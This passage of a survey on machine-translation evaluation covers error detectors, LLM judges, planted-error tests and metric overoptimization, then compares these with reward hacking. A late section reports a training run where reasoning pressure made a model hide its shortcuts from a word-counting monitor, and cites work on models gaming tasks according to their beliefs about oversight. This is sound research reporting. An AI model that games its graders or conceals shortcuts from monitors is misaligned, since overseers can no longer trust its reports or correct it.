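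Even when a judge finds the missing "not", the score may not give it enough weight. FACET grades each error from 1 for a slight change of wording to 4 for a substantial distortion, and a translation's score is the negative of the total. The leaflet that permits alcohol would score −4, the same as a correct leaflet with four slightly odd phrases. A check for dangerous translations should therefore use the most severe error instead of the total.

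FACET may also penalize good translations that depart from the wording of the source. Across the 2026 WMT systems, it gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3 and translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Each kind covered only some of the language pairs. Without human ratings, FACET's developers could not tell whether the corrected text was better or just closer to the source.

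Judging translations with a language model takes far more computation than calculating a similarity score. To reduce it, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had GPT-5.4 score up to 20 passages at a time without listing errors or explaining its scores. Scoring the whole 2026 test set still took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. Without a list of errors, a reviewer has to search each flagged passage to find what is wrong.

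### How many errors they find

WMT's 2025 competition tested how well systems mark translation errors. Lavie and colleagues compared the characters each system marked with those a human annotator had marked, giving half credit if the severity was wrong. They combined precision (the share of the system's marked characters that the annotator had also marked) and recall (the share of the annotator's marked characters that the system also marked) into an F1 score. For most languages, they also scored a second human annotator against the first. The table gives the highest score among the main entries and two versions of xCOMET, which had access to a reference translation.

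| English into | Best automatic system | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Icelandic | 28.7% | 38.2% |
| Ukrainian | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| Czech | 10.6% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Japanese | 10.1% | 12.0% |

Averaged over all languages, the best system scored 13.5% and the second human annotator scored 47.5%. Much of this gap comes from languages such as Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, where annotators often marked an entire passage as wrong. In Japanese and Chinese, where most translations were good, two humans barely agreed on where the errors were, so a low score in those languages doesn't prove that a system missed errors.

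The best system had a precision of 27.7% and a recall of 10.9%. AIP, an entry that used OpenAI's reasoning models, had the highest recall at 20.2%, but its precision was only 9.8%. AIP marked omissions with tags that covered no characters. The test counted characters, so finding an omission this way could not raise the score. When each translation counted equally, however long its errors were, AIP scored 30.3%, the highest of the automatic systems, while the second human scored 71.6%.

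The results also depend heavily on which human annotations the tools are tested against. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators re-annotated translations using a more thorough procedure. WMT's official annotations covered only 21% of the errors these translators found. xCOMET and a version of GEMBA-MQM using GPT-4o covered 81% to 85% of the official errors, but only 33% to 44% of the translators' errors. A developer who tested these tools only against the official annotations would greatly overestimate the share of errors they find.

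When annotators miss errors, a detector can also seem to raise more false alarms than it does. Kanojia and colleagues examined xCOMET's marks on some of the best translations from 2025. xCOMET found 45.8% of the errors that people had marked, but only 19.8% of its marks matched a human one. Some of the unmatched marks may have been real errors that the annotators missed. But in all seven language pairs, xCOMET marked fewer minor errors where people marked more errors, so missed errors probably don't explain all the unmatched marks.

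Omissions are particularly hard to detect. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured agreement by error category on WMT's 2023 data. For omissions, two rounds of human annotation agreed with an F1 of 0.36, while four language models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against the human annotations. For additions, the F1 was 0.26 between the human rounds and 0.11 to 0.21 for the models. Agreement was better for major errors than for minor ones.

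Combining detectors has limited benefits. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in translations of dialectal Arabic. Agreement between models was a modest sign that a marked error was real. When a real error was compared with a false alarm, the real error had more agreement 70% to 74% of the time. But adding areas that at least two other systems had marked lowered the overall score slightly, from 0.498 to 0.495. Agreement can help choose among existing marks, but it cannot recover an error that no detector marked.

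### Recognising the worst translations

A detector may not need to locate an error exactly if it can identify the translation as unusable. Lavie and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify translations that an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its best F1, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The two sentinels are the deliberately handicapped metrics that receive only the translation or only the source.

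| Detector | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 78% | 86% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 16% |
| CometKiwi22 | 84% | 58% | 55% | 13% |
| Translation-only sentinel | 80% | 54% | 32% | 11% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

CometKiwi's 84% for Egyptian Arabic is only eight points above the score of a metric that had no access to the translations. When most translations are bad, flagging all of them gives a high F1. If 61% are unusable, for example, flagging everything gives a precision of 61% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 76%. Serbian is a better test, and there Claude 4 came much closer to the second human than CometKiwi did. Many of the failed translations for these three languages were in the wrong dialect, language or script, which a reader can notice without checking the meaning.

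The Russian results are closer to the problem of fluent mistranslation, because such failures were much rarer. No method did well, and the second human scored no higher than the source-only sentinel, partly because people disagreed about which translations deserved such a low score.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid disagreements between annotators by planting the errors themselves. The best-known collection is ACES (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), which has 36,476 examples from 146 language pairs. Each example contains a good translation and one with a known error. There are 68 kinds of error, from changes to single words or characters to mistakes that take knowledge of the world to recognise. A metric is right if it gives the good translation the higher score, and its result for each kind of error is

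(right − wrong) / (right + wrong).

A metric that is right on 75 of 100 examples scores 0.5, and one that guesses scores about 0. After testing many metrics, Amrhein and colleagues recommended combining metrics with different strengths. They also advised developers to give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference.

A metric can pass such a test and still be a poor detector. Suppose it scores the correct leaflet 0.90 and the mistranslation that permits alcohol 0.89. It ranks the pair correctly, but a user who has only the second translation sees 0.89 and has no reason to suspect an error. A threshold would catch the error only if the metric also scored the mistranslation below most correct translations of other sentences.

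A 2025 test set called CoDrift contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent text that isn't in the source. Its developers varied the length of the false continuation and how closely it fitted the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. A source-based metric can therefore fail to detect that a large part of a translation is invented when the beginning is correct.

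Another set, GAMBIT+, tests for false alarms. It pairs translations that differ only in a worker's gender, which the source does not specify, so both versions are equally faithful. All the quality estimation systems analysed scored the two versions differently, and most favoured the masculine one overall. The average gap, on a normalised scale, was below 4% for some systems and above 100% for one. A system with a gap that large could flag one version and pass the other, although neither changes the meaning.

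### What 60% agreement means

Judges of translation quality often have to choose the better of two real translations rather than find a planted error. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on 1,600 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations and 1,600 pairs of Russian-to-Chinese translations, with faithfulness, fluency and style judged separately. Their method, also called FiRE, has a language model compare the two translations on each quality in turn. The table shows agreement with the human judgments of faithfulness, excluding pairs that people judged equal.

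| Method | English–Chinese | Russian–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| FiRE with DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| M-MAD (language models that debate errors) | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-3.5 | 37.9% | 39.8% |

GEMBA-MQM's results are below 50%, probably because it often found the same errors, or none, in both translations and so could not choose between them. It also used a much weaker model than FiRE. On English–German data from WMT, the two methods were nearly equal at 65.3% and 67.0%, so the advantage of direct comparison is less certain than it appears from the table.

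FiRE also has weaknesses. For English–Chinese, swapping the order of the translations changed more than 30% of the models' verdicts on average. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also favoured translations by earlier models from their own series more than people did. Even when all three human annotators agreed about faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1's verdicts matched theirs only 68.6% of the time.

Tencent's TransRubric, released with *Hy-MT3* in November 2026, scores each translation from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, such as completeness, accuracy and terminology. To compare TransRubric with people, Tencent had ten annotators with English degrees score three translations of each of 217 texts, or 651 translations in all. Experts then revised and averaged these scores to produce the standard for the comparison.

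TransRubric chose the same translation as the experts in 390 pairs (59.9%), compared with about 356 (54.7%) for the average annotator. Three of the ten annotators did better than TransRubric, but only by one to nine pairs. The comparison may favour the annotators because the standard was built from their own scores, so TransRubric is probably at least as good as a typical annotator on this task.

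For any one sentence, though, 60% agreement is weak evidence. If both translations seemed equally likely to be better beforehand, TransRubric's verdict changes the odds from even to only 3 to 2. The evidence is much stronger over many sentences. If system A is better on each of 100 sentences, and TransRubric's errors are independent, it will rate A higher on a majority of them about 97% of the time. But a consistent bias, such as a preference for literal wording, would not average out.

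Tencent also found that TransRubric's scores varied less than those of human annotators. When TransRubric scored each translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.31 points, compared with 15.57 across the ten annotators. But the first figure measures variation in one judge's repeated scores, not disagreement between judges. A single annotator who scored the same text ten times would probably also vary less than the group. Nor does low variation show that a judge detects errors, since one that gave every translation 85 points would have a standard deviation of zero. Scoring the leaflet repeatedly with TransRubric might therefore only repeat the same mistake.

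The 59.9% also doesn't measure how often TransRubric would notice a missing "not". Many of the 651 pairs may differ only slightly, and experts could reasonably disagree about them. The judge might do far better on translations that reverse an instruction, but showing that would take a test with reversals inserted on purpose.

### When systems train against the detector

A detector is most useful when developers have not used it to build the system it is checking. For example, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained ALMA-13B-R to prefer translations that CometKiwi and xCOMET had scored highly. When Gao and colleagues used FiRE to compare six systems, ALMA-13B-R was among the best according to CometKiwi but second worst for faithfulness according to FiRE, which had not been used in its training. FiRE's judgments also come from a language model, so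 the ranking alone doesn't prove that ALMA-13B-R was less faithful.

The system's own confidence becomes less useful for detecting mistranslations under almost any reward, because training makes rewarded text more probable. A system that writes the same hotel review for hundreds of source sentences is presumably very confident in that review. Sentence similarity would fail if developers used it as the reward, because an untranslated copy of the source has a similarity of exactly 1. Rewarding word alignment also favored copying.

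In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, He, Xia and colleagues (2016) used back-translation to train a system, rewarding it when a second system could recover the original from its output. Copying the source would make recovery easy, so they also used a language model to reward natural text in the target language. Their French–English system started with a tenth of the usual parallel data and did about as well as one trained on all of it. This shows that back-translation can be a useful reward, but not that it still detects errors once systems have been trained on it. The two systems could learn a consistent mistranslation that one introduces and the other reverses.

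Language-model judges can also become less reliable when used as optimization targets. Choosing translations with Prometheus 2 raised its own scores but lowered COMET and chrF scores. Checking the chosen translations with a different judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the first one's biases. Question answering may have an advantage because developers can write new questions after training, but a system could still learn to preserve the kinds of facts that questions usually cover and neglect the rest.

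None of the tests described here of LaBSE, AskQE, TREQA, TransRubric, source contribution or entailment involved training a translation system against the detector and then having people check which errors it still caught. Until someone runs such a test with planted omissions and reversed negations, the safest choice is a detector that was not used in training, with people checking a random sample of the translations it passes.

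## Is this the same failure as reward hacking in other AI systems?

Developers also train chatbots and coding assistants on scores from imperfect judges, and those models learn to raise the score without doing the task better. The basic cause is the same as in translation. The score is a proxy for something that takes a lot of work to measure, and optimization favours outputs that score higher than they should. The cases differ in how easily people can check the output and in whether the model may be using information about its judge.

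### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways optimization can destroy the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. They note that the four often occur together.

| Form | What goes wrong | Translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for random error in the score | A metric picks one of 100 nearly equal candidates |
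| Extremal | Optimization reaches outputs for which the usual relation no longer holds | Training on BLEURT produces one hotel review for hundreds of sentences |
| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it | Changing a year label raises the COMET score |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | An entrant tunes a system to the organisers' metrics in order to win |

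Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the regressional form. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is

average quality + (s − average quality) × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the candidates have an average quality of 86, with V = 1 and E = 4, a candidate that scores 91 has an expected quality of only 87. The score exaggerates its advantage fivefold, but a higher score still means a better translation on average. If quality falls as the score rises, the errors must follow some other distribution or another mechanism must be at work.

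*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy. BLEURT's high score for an irrelevant hotel review is the kind of large error that can make optimization harmful.

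Wrong-language output fits the extremal form less neatly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this form to extrapolation and suggests that typical outputs avoid the problem. This account fits beam search well, since an empty translation can be the most probable output even though random sampling rarely produces one. But LLaMAX occasionally wrote in the wrong language before it was trained on MetricX, and the training only made the error common.

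*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal form as a case where proxy and goal are related but not causally, so changing one may not affect the other. The year label is a clear example because it cannot improve a translation. The deletions that BLEU tuning encouraged are harder to classify and could count as causal or extremal. Matches with a reference usually come from translating well, but the system increased its proportion of matches by leaving out difficult words.

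The adversarial form of Goodhart's law fits worst, because developers who tune to COMET usually want good translations too, so their goals only partly differ from the organisers'. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this form is too broad and that it depends on agents, while at least two of the other forms have statistical definitions. It also doubts that the regressional form belongs under Goodhart's law.

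### Does quality fall, or only lag behind the score?

A score can be inflated while quality is still improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "over-optimization" only for the stage at which true quality falls as the proxy score rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this stage in language models that follow written instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized answers against the smaller models and recorded the large model's scores for those answers.

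They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, just as QE reranking does. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the large model's score first rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.92 with 20 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 147, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on up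 to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data improved results. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its proxy score exceeded its true score by almost as much, so a stronger translation model might be no safer. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The small drift penalty in the MetricX experiment also did not prevent the collapse into the wrong language.

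Some training methods, including the one used for ALMA-13B-R, learn directly from human or automatic preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits such methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

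At least two translation experiments show the same shape. In one, BLEU rises and then falls as beams get wider, although the proxy is the model's own probability. In *RIVAL*, the reward rose throughout training against a fixed reward model, while GPT-4o's ratings of the subtitles improved and then declined. Neither experiment measured quality with human judgments, but the original also used a model in place of people.

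The hotel reviews and the output in the wrong language are cases of harm, because the final system is obviously worse than the original. They show that quality can fall a long way, but not where it peaked. For the subtler errors, the evidence is mostly of a gap between metric scores and human ratings. The work on metric interference showed that Unbabel's COMET score was higher than its human ratings justified, but nobody knows whether less tuning would have produced better translations.

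The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues comes closest to settling this question. People found more errors in translations selected from 128 candidates with MetricX-QE than in greedy output. But the baseline for best-of-n is a single random sample, which may be worse than greedy output, so the selected translations could be worse than greedy output and still better than the average candidate.

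A direct test would have people mark errors in the translations that a metric chose from pools of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates. With 400 passages, this would require 2,400 annotated translations for each language pair. Researchers should plot accuracy separately from overall quality, because accuracy may peak at a smaller pool size.

### When a correlation breaks

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference system, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy produces a system with a lower true reward than the reference system.

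This definition refines an earlier one, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Under the earlier definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two systems in the opposite order from the true reward. Nearly every translation metric would be hackable in this sense, since none ranks all systems as people do. The newer definition is stricter. It covers the system that wrote hotel reviews, provided that BLEURT correlated with quality on the original system's output, but not a system whose score is inflated but whose translations are better than before.

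The metric also has to correlate with human ratings before training starts. If a model can barely translate a language and the metric scores a copy of the source above all the model's real attempts, there is no useful correlation for training to break, and the metric was a bad reward from the beginning. Developers should therefore measure the correlation on samples from the model they are about to train. A correlation from WMT is a poor substitute because it comes from many systems, some much better than others.

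### Adding rewards together

Several fixes to translation training add a second reward. Li, Woo and colleagues studied how this can go wrong in mathematics and programming. They trained a small language model on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a short response. When the model was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, its entire response was "1", but the correct answer is 4.

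This can happen even when both rewards measure something useful, because one is easier to earn. Suppose a translation system can write in two styles. The first always sounds natural but is faithful half the time. The second is faithful 90% of the time and sounds natural half the time. With one point for each quality, the first style averages 1.5 points and the second 1.4. Training favours the first, so a system that began with the second style would fall from 90% faithful to 50%. Li, Woo and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of GRPO and a choice between two such options, that training always ends up with the easier reward, even if the model starts by favouring the other option.

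Their remedy is to reward the easier quality only when the output also has the more important one. In the example, the first style now averages 1.0 point, while the second still averages 1.4 if all its natural-sounding translations are faithful. With Qwen3-4B, this method solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for adding the two rewards, and its responses were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. Reducing the weight of the easier reward only delayed the failure, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

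Two of the translation repairs work like this. One gives the worst possible reward to any output in the wrong language, and the other counts speed only if the MetricX score is high enough. Adding BLEU to COMET is different, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. But a condition based on MetricX would be less reliable than a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem exactly, because it would still let through every error that MetricX misses.

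### Metrics and reward models

Researchers who build translation metrics and those who build reward models for chatbots work on nearly the same problem. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) finds that fewer than 10% of each field's citations go to the other, and argues that this separation leads both fields to repeat mistakes.

The main difference is in the training data. COMET learns to predict ratings, while a reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

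1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If A's reward is 2 higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 model with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task was to identify which of two translations people had rated higher when the ratings were close. The other two models in the table, both general-purpose language models, performed best in the benchmark's original tests.

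| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| German–English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi, the older and much smaller metric, won clearly for English–Chinese and nearly tied for first for English–German, but it came last in both directions into English. This is a good reason to include translation metrics when testing reward models. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol beat CometKiwi easily in WMT's 2026 competition, so the result does not show that CometKiwi is the better judge today.

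Gehrmann also had language models judge whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its article. The models did worse than a metric trained for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, although human raters agreed only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. Agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, as is agreement between related translation metrics.

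The move to learned metrics removed some failures and introduced others. Gehrmann writes that metrics of meaning greatly reduced reward hacking because, unlike word overlap, they did not reward relevant words in text that wasn't fluent. But BLEURT, one of the metrics he cites from this period, rewarded the garbled hotel review, which BLEU would not have done.

### Training away the visible sign of a problem

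A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows how optimization can hide a problem without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses this existing run to estimate how training on a model's written reasoning affects reward hacking, the use of shortcuts to earn the reward.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

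If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

Clumsy wording can play a similar role in translation, because it prompts readers to check the text. If training removes awkward phrasing faster than errors of meaning, the remaining errors become harder to notice. The simultaneous translation system may be a mild example, because reinforcement learning made many of its translations smoother but introduced omissions in a few. However, reinforcement learning also made some translations more faithful, whereas the training in Google's run reduced the mentions of shortcuts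 but not the shortcuts themselves.

### Evidence and intent

Translation is easier to check than most chatbot output, because the source gives a bilingual reader nearly everything needed to spot an omission or a reversed instruction. An answer to an open question has no such text to compare it with. Mathematics and programming are easier still in one respect, because a program can often check the result without a person.

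Machine translation also has decades of human ratings alongside automatic scores, from the DARPA evaluations to WMT's yearly competitions. Researchers can use them to see where a metric and people disagree, without building a stand-in for human judgment as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. But the ratings mostly cover finished systems and rarely include the same system at several stages of optimization, which researchers would need to plot the over-optimization curve.

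Some recent work on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, raises the question of intent. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in such models. Both findings suggest that these models can represent something about the grader or about what they are doing, though neither by itself proves that they intend to deceive.

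The translation results can be explained without assuming that the model deliberately exploits the metric. When a metric chooses among 128 candidates, the translation model stays the same and receives no information about the metric, yet the final output can still exploit the metric's errors. Training does change the model, but exploitation can begin with a few outputs that score well by accident, which the next update makes more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies, and over-optimization still occurred. Current translation systems are often general-purpose language models, so researchers cannot rule out that one might respond to what it knows about the metric scoring it, and the translation experiments did not test for this.
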